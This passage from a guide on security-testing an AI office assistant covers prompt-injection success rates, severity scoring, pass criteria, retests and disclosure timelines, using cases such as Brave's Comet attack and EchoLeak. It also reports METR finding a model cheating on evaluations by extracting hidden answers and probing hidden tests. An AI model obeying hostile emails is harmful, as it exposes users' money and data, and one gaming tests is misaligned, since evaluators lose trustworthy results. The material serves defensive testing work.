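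An agent with a low attack success rate can still be vulnerable in many scenarios. Attackers succeeded in only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, but they found a working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. The success rate also depends on the denominator. Dziemian and colleagues divide successes by all attempts, which gives 3.2% overall. Participants saw each response before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and dividing by the 67,634 responses they submitted would give 12.8%.

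Some successful attacks failed when the researchers ran them again on the same model. Attacks that had beaten the most robust model had success rates of 44% to 81% against the others, while attacks that had beaten weak models rarely worked on strong ones. The organisers published 95 attacks, but chose ones that hadn't worked on any closed model, so a model that resisted them would prove little. They offer tests against the full collection on request, which would be more useful to a small company.

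Dziemian and colleagues consider their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. This accounts for what attackers know, but more skilled attackers could succeed more often. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models by sending a prompt, observing the response and trying again. GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a copy of the competition's set, compared with 13% for human attackers.

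OpenAI produced those figures itself, but GPT-Red also succeeded outside the benchmark. It developed attacks on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then used them on the real machine. The machine's agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordered another item worth over $100 to sell at the same price, and cancelled a customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which now fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. In results from Anthropic, a competitor, attackers had a 20.0% chance of breaking GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts, compared with 2.0% for Opus 5 (Schneier on Security, *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, 2026). The two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol don't contradict each other, because OpenAI's covers an attacker the model had trained against, while Anthropic's covers indirect attacks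 and allows more attempts. A buyer who saw only OpenAI's figure would think the model much more secure than a buyer who saw only Anthropic's.

### When testers can't agree what counts as success

Testers with good access may still not get a usable number. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR both the final checkpoint and a version without guardrails, along with the raw chain of thought and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own harness. METR tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it would complete in half of its attempts.

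The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness.

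| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR already had a rule for cheating, which it normally counts as failure, but it still didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Instead of relying on these numbers, METR used other benchmark results from OpenAI and the general trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

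OpenAI had the right to review the post, but METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. METR also warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, since OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information.

METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, at between 75 and 350 minutes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that human reviewers found some of GPT-5.4's successes came from cheating, and that removing them cut its estimated time horizon from about 13 hours to 6.

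These were capability tests, but a penetration test can have the same problem. If the testers use an AI agent to attack the office assistant, the attacking agent might edit the payment simulator's log instead of getting a payment through. The score alone wouldn't show this, so somebody has to read the transcripts. NIST reported that when CAISI reviewed transcripts of one set of hacking exercises, it found three cases in which GPT-5 had looked up the solution online.

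### Rating severity

Ordinary penetration testers commonly rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each one from 0 to 10. They record whether an attacker can work remotely, how complex the attack is, and whether it needs an account or help from a user. They also rate the damage to confidentiality (who can read data), integrity (whether data and actions are genuine) and availability (whether the system keeps working).

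CVSS works well for the harness, which is ordinary software, and it captures part of a hijacking. Under version 3.1, a remote attack that needs no account or user action and seriously damages integrity scores 7.5 (high). A hostile invoice that triggers a forbidden payment could fit that description. If the testers rate the attack's complexity as high because it depends on conditions the attacker can't control, the score drops to 5.9 (medium). This complexity rating is the closest CVSS comes to including a success rate, so attacks that work 2% and 40% of the time could get the same score.

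The damage scale has only three levels: none, low and high, so a forged payment of $5,000 could score the same as one of $500,000. Customers can adjust a score for their own systems, but the basic score doesn't reflect what a particular company lets its agent do. Version 4.0 added an optional entry for how well a system recovers, which doesn't affect the score. Harm without an attacker, like the cancelled gym booking, can't be scored because there is no exploit.

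CAISI's five malicious goals show why testers need to consider consequences separately. In one, the agent sent a harmless email to an untrusted recipient. In another, it emailed out the user's five largest files, deleted the originals and sent a ransom demand. The 57% average success rate gave these equal weight. CAISI argues that developers should take mass data theft seriously even when the success rate is low.

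For the office assistant, the testers could report a CVSS score for customers who expect one, along with a second rating based on the assistant's permissions and how easily its actions can be undone.

| What a stranger's email causes | Success per attempt | What limits the harm | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant files a newsletter in the wrong folder | 60% | The user can move it back | Low |
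| The model requests a forbidden payment, but the payment code blocks it | 40% | One working control | Medium |
| The assistant pays the stranger up to $200 | 5% | A daily cap, though the money may be lost | High |
| The assistant forwards the user's mailbox to the stranger | 2% | Nothing, and nobody can recall the data | Critical |

The least reliable attack gets the highest rating because its harm is severe and permanent, and another attempt costs the attacker almost nothing. OpenAI recommends reporting the expected cost per success where testers can measure repeated attempts. At a 2% success rate, an attacker needs an average of 50 emails per success. If the company let the assistant send mail only to approved addresses, the rating would fall even though the model would be just as easy to fool.

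Testers should rate a chain of flaws as a whole, because flaws that seem harmless on their own can combine into a serious attack, as CAISI found with ChatGPT Agent.

### What a usable report states

Two documents from 2026 give guidance on reporting, but neither fully covers a test like the office assistant's. In its playbook on evaluating frontier models, published in May, OpenAI asks evaluators to state whether they are estimating what a system can do, testing its safeguards or comparing systems, because each needs a different set-up. A comparison needs the same tasks, scoring and budget for every system, while a test of safeguards needs the strongest attack that a realistic adversary could make. The playbook leaves open how to evaluate harmful tendencies in the model itself, so it helps little with cases like the gym booking.

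The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union, published the other document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July. It doesn't cover red teaming or tests of agents, although it notes that many of its practices also apply to agents. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the network's next guidance will pay particular attention to agents. Until then, the developer and testers can adapt both documents. The example below assumes an average cost of $5 per run.

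| Item | Entry for the office assistant |
|---|---|
| Claim | How well the assistant resists hostile email from a stranger |
| Version | Build identifier, model version, provider and test dates |
| Harness | All tools on; payments simulated; email filter on |
| Access | Source code and logs; no model internals |
| Budget | Three testers for three weeks; $6,000 of model use |
| Attempts | 900 while developing attacks; then 300 measured attempts, with ten attacks run 30 times each |
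| Scoring rule | The definitions of successful and blocked attacks in the scope |
| Not tested | The real bank connection; backdoors in the model; attacks with the email filter off |

The report needs to separate the 900 development attempts from the 300 measured ones. While developing an attack, testers keep changing the text and may choose a version that worked by luck. According to the network, tuning a test on the data that supplies the final result is one of the most common and consequential mistakes. The testers should therefore stop changing the attacks before measuring them, and use invoices and user requests they haven't tried before.

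Splitting the 300 attempts across ten attacks also limits what testers can conclude about each attack. If every attempt fails, the average success rate across the ten attacks is probably below 1%. But testers tried each attack only 30 times, so any one of them could still have a success rate of nearly 10%.

A test's budget can change the result as much as the product does. OpenAI cites tests in which the UK AI Security Institute increased an agent's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the limit. If the office assistant's testers were still finding new attacks on their last day, they should say so in the report, because they would probably have found more with more time.

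An assistant can also look secure in testing because it does very little. One that refuses every payment can't pay a stranger, but it is useless to customers. The testers should include legitimate invoices and report how many the assistant handled correctly. They should also record any sign that the assistant recognised the test.

The network recommends keeping full logs and the exact settings, because summary statistics are not enough to check or reproduce a result. Public versions can leave some of this out. In advice summarised by UK AISI, Canada's AI safety institute recommends being open about an evaluation's purpose and methods but withholding details that would help attackers.

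### Agreeing in advance what counts as a pass

Suppose two of the 300 measured attempts get a forbidden payment through. The developer, close to launch, might argue that a 0.7% rate is excellent, while the testers might answer that the assistant can be made to pay strangers. Both descriptions are accurate, and the scope's definition of a successful attack doesn't determine whether the company can release the product.

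The parties can avoid this argument by writing down the pass criteria before they see any results. The network recommends a similar practice, preregistration, in which evaluators agree on their objectives and approach before collecting data. For the office assistant, the criteria could be:

- A successful attack at any stage, including development, blocks release until the developer fixes the flaw.
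- More than 15 blocked attacks in the 300 measured attempts also block release, unless a named director accepts the risk in writing.
- An unprompted violation blocks release if the user can't undo the harm. The head of security decides on any others and records the reason.
- The assistant must correctly handle at least 95 of 100 legitimate invoices.
- If a fault in the simulator or logs spoils a run, the testers repeat it and describe the fault in the report.

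Under these criteria, the two successful attacks block the release, however low their success rate. The developer can still object that the testers misread a transcript, but can't change the standard because of the result. Software should check the payments and leaked data where possible. If a model grades anything else, the testers should compare a sample of its grades with human judgements.

The threshold for blocked attacks is a business decision, and another company might choose a different one. But the developer should not present a pass as proof of safety, because an assistant that lets through 0.1% of attacks would still block all 300 attempts in a test about 74% of the time.

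Repeating the test makes a pass even easier. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the assistant has a 22% chance of withstanding all 300 attempts in a set. If the developer can order three sets and show customers only the best, the chance of a perfect result rises to 53%. The contract should therefore fix the number of measured attempts and require the report to include every set the testers ran on the same build.

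## Fixing, retesting and disclosure timelines

Under the pass criteria above, one forged payment blocks the office assistant's release until the developer fixes the flaw. The contract must also specify who repairs the flaw, how the testers check the repair, and when anyone outside the two companies learns of the flaw. Software security has written norms on these points, but most of the deadlines come from people who look for flaws uninvited.

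### The norms for ordinary software

In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately, then publishes it after a fix or an agreed deadline. The international standard *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (ISO/IEC 29147, 2018) covers how vendors receive reports and tell users about repairs. Its companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers how vendors investigate and repair the flaws. ISO confirmed 29147 in 2024 and now lists it for revision.

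Under ISO/IEC 29147, no single fixed process applies to every case. A disclosure timeline is an optional part of a company's public policy, so companies that follow the standard don't have to promise a date. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability handling processes* (2019) calls for more structure in the vendor's internal policy, which should name who is responsible at each stage, set a target schedule for developing fixes, and include safeguards against leaks before a fix is released.

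Finders and coordinators set the deadlines. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between finders and vendors, normally publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* lets it publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the repair requires a change to a standard or to the core of an operating system. CERT/CC considers 45 days a tough deadline for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter one would help.

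Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to patch a flaw before it publishes the details. It wants vendors to feel some urgency because attackers sometimes already know about the flaws it reports (Google Project Zero, 2019). Under its *90+30 policy*, if a vendor releases a patch within the 90 days, the team waits 30 days after the release so that users have time to install it. If the patch comes out on day 47, the team publishes the details on day 77. If there is no patch by day 90, the team publishes immediately, unless it has granted a grace period of up to 14 days. Vendors get seven days instead of 90 if attackers are exploiting the flaw.

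The team added the extra 30 days in 2021. The year before, it had published on day 90 regardless of when the patch appeared, hoping that vendors would patch early to give their users time to update. Willis (2021), a member of the team, reported that patching didn't get significantly faster and that vendors still worried about details coming out before most users had updated. He acknowledged that the new delay also withholds details that defenders use to test patches and look for related flaws. He expected to shorten the periods to 84 and 28 days in 2022. The team still used 90-day deadlines in late 2026.

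Since July 2025, Google Project Zero has also been running a trial in which it announces the vendor, the product and the date the deadline expires within about a week of reporting a flaw. The announcement contains no technical details. The trial responds to what Willis (2025) calls the "upstream patch gap", in which a supplier has a fix ready but the companies that build on its product haven't yet passed it to their users. The team was still updating its public list under the trial in November 2026.

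### Why a commissioned test has no publication date

Someone who finds a flaw without being hired has no contract with the vendor, so threatening to publish is the main way to make a slow vendor act. Hired testers work under a contract, and the developer normally owns their report and may never publish it. The standards make a similar distinction. ISO/IEC 29147 covers reports that arrive from outside, "not through organized internal assurance and evaluation efforts", while ISO/IEC 30111 also covers flaws that a company learns of internally. A test that the developer commissions seems to count as internal.

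Testers' silence about a flaw is usually harmless if the developer fixes it before launch, because no customer was ever exposed to it. But if the flaw goes unfixed, testers bound by a confidentiality agreement can't simply report it to a coordinator, and CERT/CC advises people to consider the legal implications of such an agreement before they report anything. If the parties want the testers to be free to warn someone after a certain date, they have to write that date into the contract.

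### The release date is the real deadline

Suppose the testers find that refunds skip the approved-supplier check. The fault is in the office assistant's own code, which nobody outside the company uses yet, so a 45-day or 90-day disclosure deadline would protect no one. The developer must not release the assistant with the flaw in it, however long the repair takes, but it can launch without refunds and add them later.

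This reasoning depends on the earlier definition of release as the day the assistant first reads real mail. It fails for components that other companies already use. If the rented model obeys a certain style of hostile text, customers of other products built on that model are already at risk when the testers find this. A flaw in the connected accounting service likewise puts its other customers at risk.

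A single test can therefore produce findings with different deadlines. For the developer's own code, the deadline is the release date, and it moves if the release moves. For a shared component, an ordinary disclosure period should start when its owner receives the report.

### Who has to make the repair

ISO/IEC 29147 defines the vendor as whoever is responsible for fixing the flaw. With an agent, several companies may fit that description. In Brave's attack on Comet, the hostile text was in a Reddit comment, the model followed it, and the browser's tools carried out the steps. Perplexity's account site accepted an unusual form of its own address, and the login code came from the user's Gmail.

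Breaking any of these links might have stopped that attack, but Reddit and Google had done nothing unusual. Chaikin and Sahib recommend fixes mostly to the browser, which is Comet's harness. They want it to keep the user's instructions separate from page content, check each proposed action against what the user asked for, and get the user's confirmation before sensitive steps such as sending an email. They also recommend separating agent browsing from ordinary browsing, so that a user who only wants a summary doesn't hand over access to every logged-in account.

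The office assistant's developer could assign findings like this:

| Where the flaw lies | Example | Who can remove it | What the developer can do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | It obeys text that imitates the accounts department | The laboratory | Enforce payment limits in code |
| Harness | Refunds skip the supplier check | The developer | Switch refunds off |
| Connected tool | The accounting service lets any connected program change a supplier's bank details | The service's owner | Give the assistant read-only access |
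| Several parts together | The model believes a false invoice, and the approval screen cuts off the account number | The laboratory and the developer | Repair the screen first, but keep both findings open |

A finding without a named owner can go unfixed for a long time. Even within one company, a fix may need several teams, as OpenAI's changes after UK AISI's reports probably did. When the model and the harness belong to separate companies, the developer also has to persuade the other company's engineers that the problem is theirs to fix.

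The developer shouldn't wait for the laboratory to fix the model if it can protect users by changing its own code. A laboratory may need months to train a better model, and the new one may have other weaknesses, while adding a payment rule might take a few days. The developer should still report the model's weakness, because other companies that rent the model may have no such rule.

The upstream patch gap can occur here too. The earlier advice was to ask the laboratory to keep the model version unchanged during the test. A developer that stays on that version after launch won't receive the laboratory's repair. Switching to the new version brings the repair along with every other change, so some of the test results may no longer apply.

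When the developer of a hosted product updates its servers, every customer has the repair, so there is little need for a 30-day period in which users install a patch. That period still makes sense if customers run the harness on their own computers, or if other companies have to move to a new model version themselves.

### A filter may block only the testers' wording

When an assistant obeys instructions in a hostile email, the quickest fix is often a filter that recognises that email. ISO/IEC 29147 counts any change that removes or mitigates a flaw as remediation, so a filter qualifies, and it may be well worth having as a first step. But the assistant may still obey the same instruction when it is worded differently, which would mean the underlying weakness remains.

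When Project Zero finds a variant of a flaw it has already reported, it adds the variant to the existing report without setting a new deadline, so the vendor gains no time by making a narrow repair. The office assistant's contract could similarly keep the original finding open if a new wording causes the same forbidden action through the same weakness.

Saved attacks are useful long after the test. OpenAI improved its monitoring by measuring it against a set of jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute had found. The office assistant's developer could likewise run the testers' old attack emails against every new build. But engineers gradually adjust the product to the saved attacks, so the formal retest still needs the variations that the testers withheld.

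### A retest worked through

Suppose one hostile invoice caused a forbidden payment in 30 of 100 attempts before the repair and in none of 100 afterwards. The repair clearly helped, because an attack with a 30% success rate would practically never fail 100 times in a row. But the remaining success rate could still be about 3%, by the rule of three (three divided by the number of attempts). At that rate, an attacker would need to send an average of 33 emails per stolen payment.

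Retests are less informative when the original attack was already unreliable. If an attack worked 2% of the time and the repair did nothing, there would still be about a 13% chance that 100 attempts would all fail, and the developer could easily wrongly conclude that the repair had worked. With 300 attempts, the chance that all of them fail drops to about 0.2%.

The testers also need to know whether the repair works beyond the original email and whether it has damaged the product. A retest of the invoice attack could have four parts, with results such as these:

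| What the testers send | Runs | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original text, including any spelling mistakes | 100 | No forbidden payments | The repair stops this email most or all of the time |
| Ten new wordings of the same instruction | 100 | 8 forbidden payments | A filter recognises the old text, and the weakness remains |
| The same instruction in attachments and web pages | 100 | 3 forbidden payments | The repair doesn't cover every way in |
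| Legitimate invoices | 100 | 97 handled correctly | The assistant is still usable |

A developer who ran only the first part would have released this build. Under the contract term above, the finding stays open and the engineers try again. At the earlier average of $5 per run, the 400 runs cost $2,000. The main test used up the $6,000 in the scope, so the retest needs its own budget.

A repair in the payment code takes much less work to check. A few dozen of the scripted requests described earlier, covering each type of payment and each way of marking a payment as an exception, give better evidence than hundreds of emails. This is another reason to prefer such repairs where possible. The testers should still run some emails through the whole product, in case the assistant has another way of paying.

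### Which later changes call for a new test

A passed retest applies to one build. The AI Security Institute's advice to test again after significant changes leaves each company to decide what is significant. For the office assistant, the contract could answer in advance:

| Change | Minimum response |
|---|---|
| The laboratory updates or replaces the model | Run all the measured attacks again, with some new ones and the legitimate invoices |
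| A new tool or connected service | Attack it alone and in combination with the existing tools |
| A wider permission, such as a higher payment limit | Rate every open finding again, and rerun the attacks that could use the permission |
| A new source of outside text, or longer memory | Plant hostile text in the new source |
| New standing instructions or a changed filter | Run the saved attacks and some rewordings |
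| Somebody publishes an attack on a similar product | Adapt it and try it within a week |
| A new colour scheme | None, unless it affects the approval screen |

Changes to permissions are the easiest to overlook. Someone may raise the assistant's daily payment cap from $200 to $5,000 in a settings page, without touching the code or telling an engineer. The attack success rate stays the same, but each successful attack can now cost the company 25 times as much, so a finding the company had accepted may no longer be acceptable.

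The developer may not know when the model changes, so it should ask the laboratory for advance notice, perhaps 30 days. It should also run a small set of new attacks every few months, even when nothing has changed, because attackers learn. OpenAI describes prompt injection as an open challenge that it expects to work on for years, and it continuously searches for new attacks on its deployed agents.

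### Two timelines from released agents

Developers rarely publish the dates of repairs they make before launch, but two cases from 2025 show how repairs went on agents that customers were already using. The cases are Brave's attack on Comet and EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Teams. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that researchers at the security start-up Aim Security found that an attacker could obtain a user's sensitive data by sending a single email, even if the user clicked on nothing.

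| Step | Comet | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 25 July 2025, with a report to Perplexity the same day | January 2025, followed by a report to Microsoft |
| First fix | 27 July | April |
| Sign that the fix was incomplete | 28 July, in Brave's retest | May, when Microsoft found further problems |
| Apparent repair | 13 August, in Brave's final test | By 11 June |
| Publication | 20 August | 11 June |
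| Afterwards | Brave found that this kind of attack still worked and reported it again | Microsoft said no customers were affected |

Brave gave Perplexity notice of publication on 11 August and published 26 days after its report. Aim waited about five months because it had decided not to publish until Microsoft had fully fixed the flaw. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was very long for such a flaw. He attributed the wait partly to the problem being new, since it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the flaw to them.

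If Aim had reported the flaw in January and followed CERT/CC's usual rule, it would have published by the middle of March, before Microsoft's first fix. Under Project Zero's rule, it would have published in April or May, probably before the final fix. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives Aim's severity score for the flaw as 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft reported that nobody had exploited it, and customers didn't have to install anything to get the fixes, so the wait seems to have done little harm. But Aim couldn't have known that in advance, and customers spent those months using a product with a flaw they had no way to learn about.

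The Comet case shows the problem with the opposite rule of publishing only after a complete repair. Brave waited for an apparently successful test, but the repair still didn't hold. Its account omits the number of attempts in that test, so the pass may have rested on very few. If no complete repair for prompt injection exists, a finder who waits for one may never publish.

These cases are only a rough guide to a test before release. Brave and Aim had no contract with the companies whose products they attacked, and Brave was also a competitor. Both worked without the developer's source code, and Aim spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned. Hired testers with the code could find the cause much sooner. After release, a developer has a strong reason to hurry because customers are at risk, but it can't easily withdraw a feature that people depend on. Before release, it can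 easily remove the feature, but it may be tempted to accept a weak fix to keep its launch date. The more useful lesson is that the first fix failed in both cases, so a schedule with room for only one retest is optimistic.

### When rivals have the same flaw

Gruss worried that EchoLeak might apply to other companies' agents, such as Salesforce's Agentforce, and hoped publication would alert them. Brave then tested other AI browsers and concluded that indirect prompt injection is "a systemic challenge facing the entire category of AI-powered browsers" (quoted in Willison's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*). An attack on one agent often works on others, as the public competitions also found. If the testers tell only the office assistant's developer, its competitors stay exposed, but publishing the attack's exact text as soon as their client is safe gives attackers something to try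 on everyone else.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and colleagues, proposes a system for reporting flaws. Researchers would follow agreed rules of engagement and use a standard form that makes it easier for a company to reproduce a flaw and judge its importance. Developers would run disclosure programmes that protect the people who report flaws and accept a wide range of them, including harmful behaviour that isn't a security problem. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to all the companies and other parties the flaw might affect.

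The last proposal matters most for attacks that transfer between products, and is the hardest to carry out. Each additional recipient could leak the attack before a fix exists, and some recipients compete with the company that paid for the test. CERT/CC limits this risk by sharing unpublished details with people it trusts who can contribute to a solution. These often include vendors whose products turn out not to be vulnerable.

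Parts of the system now exist. Companies pledged at the White House in 2023 to encourage outside reporting, but Stanford HAI noted in February 2025 that they had kept the pledge unevenly. HackerOne introduced a safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share vulnerability information with each other, though this does not directly benefit small developers. EchoLeak received an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, so existing disclosure processes can handle at least some hijacking attacks. They are less suited to the cancelled gym booking, which involved no attacker.

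Informal influence can help too. *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, which gives Brave's side, claims that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its ChatGPT Atlas browser. That is good for users, but it depended on Brave being free to publish.

Companies may also dispute that a finding is a flaw. PPC Land reported that Perplexity allegedly marked another team's reports about Comet as "not applicable" because it saw no security impact. The reports described an attack in which commands hidden in a link made the assistant send a user's data to an outside server. CERT/CC handles such disputes by publishing the vendor's statement alongside its own assessment. The office assistant's testers can do the same in their report, and the scope's definition of a successful attack should prevent most of these disputes.

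For the office assistant, the testers could write a short description of any attack likely to work elsewhere, leaving out the developer's name and product. The developer would send the description to the laboratory and ask the laboratory to warn its other customers. If nothing happened within an agreed time, the testers could take the description to CERT/CC. The confidentiality clause would need an exception for this, and the parties should agree on that exception before anyone knows whose product has the problem.

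### Legal deadlines that a contract cannot extend

Some reports are compulsory. A promise of confidentiality doesn't excuse a company from a legal duty to notify the authorities, and the contract should say so plainly. Three sets of rules are especially relevant:

| Rules | Who must report | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties from 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers of software and connected devices on the EU market | Attackers actively exploit a flaw in the product, or a severe incident affects its security | Early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours; for an exploited flaw, a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available |
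| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories with the most advanced models | A serious incident involving the model | First report within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident", as the law defines it | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

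The Code, which is voluntary, and SB 53 apply to the laboratory, not to the office assistant's developer. The Cyber Resilience Act could apply to the developer if it sells the assistant in Europe as an app or a browser extension. If the developer offers only a website, it is less clear whether the Act applies, and the developer should take legal advice.

An ordinary finding from a test before release doesn't trigger any of these reporting deadlines, because nobody has exploited the flaw or suffered harm. Under SB 53, a model's deception of its developer to get around controls can count as a critical safety incident, but the law explicitly excludes deception in an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. An agent that breaks out of a test and into another company's systems is a harder case, because the harm is real even though the product is unreleased. Developers covered by these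 rules should ask their lawyers before testing begins which reports an escape would require.

The testers may be the first to see evidence that triggers a reporting deadline, such as signs that a real intruder is using a flaw in a connected service. A 24-hour deadline leaves no time to wait for the written report, so the testers can also use the telephone contacts in the scope to report this evidence.

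Most of the Cyber Resilience Act's other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to report any flaw they find in a component to whoever makes or maintains it. Whether a model accessed over the internet counts as a component may depend on how the product uses it. Either way, the developer has good reason to report flaws in the model.

### A model schedule

The schedule below adds disclosure to the earlier calendar, in which the testers deliver their report six weeks before release. The 45-day, 90-day and 30-day periods come from CERT/CC and Project Zero. The other periods are only suggestions.

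| Step | When | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the developer | The same day for any finding that would block release; otherwise in the report | Includes the exact attack and the conditions of the test |
| Notice to the owner of a shared component | Within two working days of confirming the flaw | The developer sends it; the testers may do so if the developer hasn't after five working days |
| Repair plan | One week after the report | Names an owner, a repair and a date for every finding |
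| Retest | Two weeks before release | Covers the original attacks, rewordings and legitimate use |
| Release decision | One week before release | An open finding that blocks release delays the launch or removes the feature |
| Notice to other affected suppliers | As soon as the testers can show that an attack is likely to transfer | At least 45 days before anyone publishes the full details |
| Public summary | Within 30 days after release | States who tested what, the main results, and what the test left out |
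| Full details | 30 days after the repair reaches users, once the 45 days for other suppliers have passed | The agreed review and redaction terms apply |
| Unfixed flaw in a shared component | 90 days after notice to its owner | The testers may publish the risk and ways to reduce it, but no working attack |
| Flaw under active attack | Seven days after notice to its owner | The testers may warn the public sooner if users can protect themselves |

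Suppose the testers find a weakness in the rented model nine weeks before release and notify the laboratory that day. The 90 days end 27 days after the planned launch. The developer therefore can't count on the laboratory's repair arriving in time, and has to decide whether its own payment controls are enough to launch without it. If the laboratory repairs the model on day 40 and the developer adopts the new version at once, the full details can come out on day 70, a week after launch, provided that other affected suppliers heard about the attack by day 25. But the new version arrives 23 days before release, shortly before the retest, and the developer has to run all the measured attacks on it again.

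The rule on unfixed flaws is more lenient than that of Project Zero, which publishes technical details when a vendor misses the deadline. The threat of full publication puts pressure on vendors to patch ordinary flaws, which they can usually do. This rule is more lenient because a laboratory may have no complete fix for a model that sometimes obeys hostile text, and a published attack would help criminals for as long as the weakness lasted. But withholding the attack text removes some of the pressure, so the testers should review the decision every 90 days and report publicly whether the owner has made progress.

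Customers can act on a warning that doesn't explain how to carry out the attack. The office assistant's developer could tell them that hidden instructions in an email may occasionally mislead the assistant, but that the assistant can't pay anyone outside the approved list. The developer could also tell them to check the account number before approving a new supplier.
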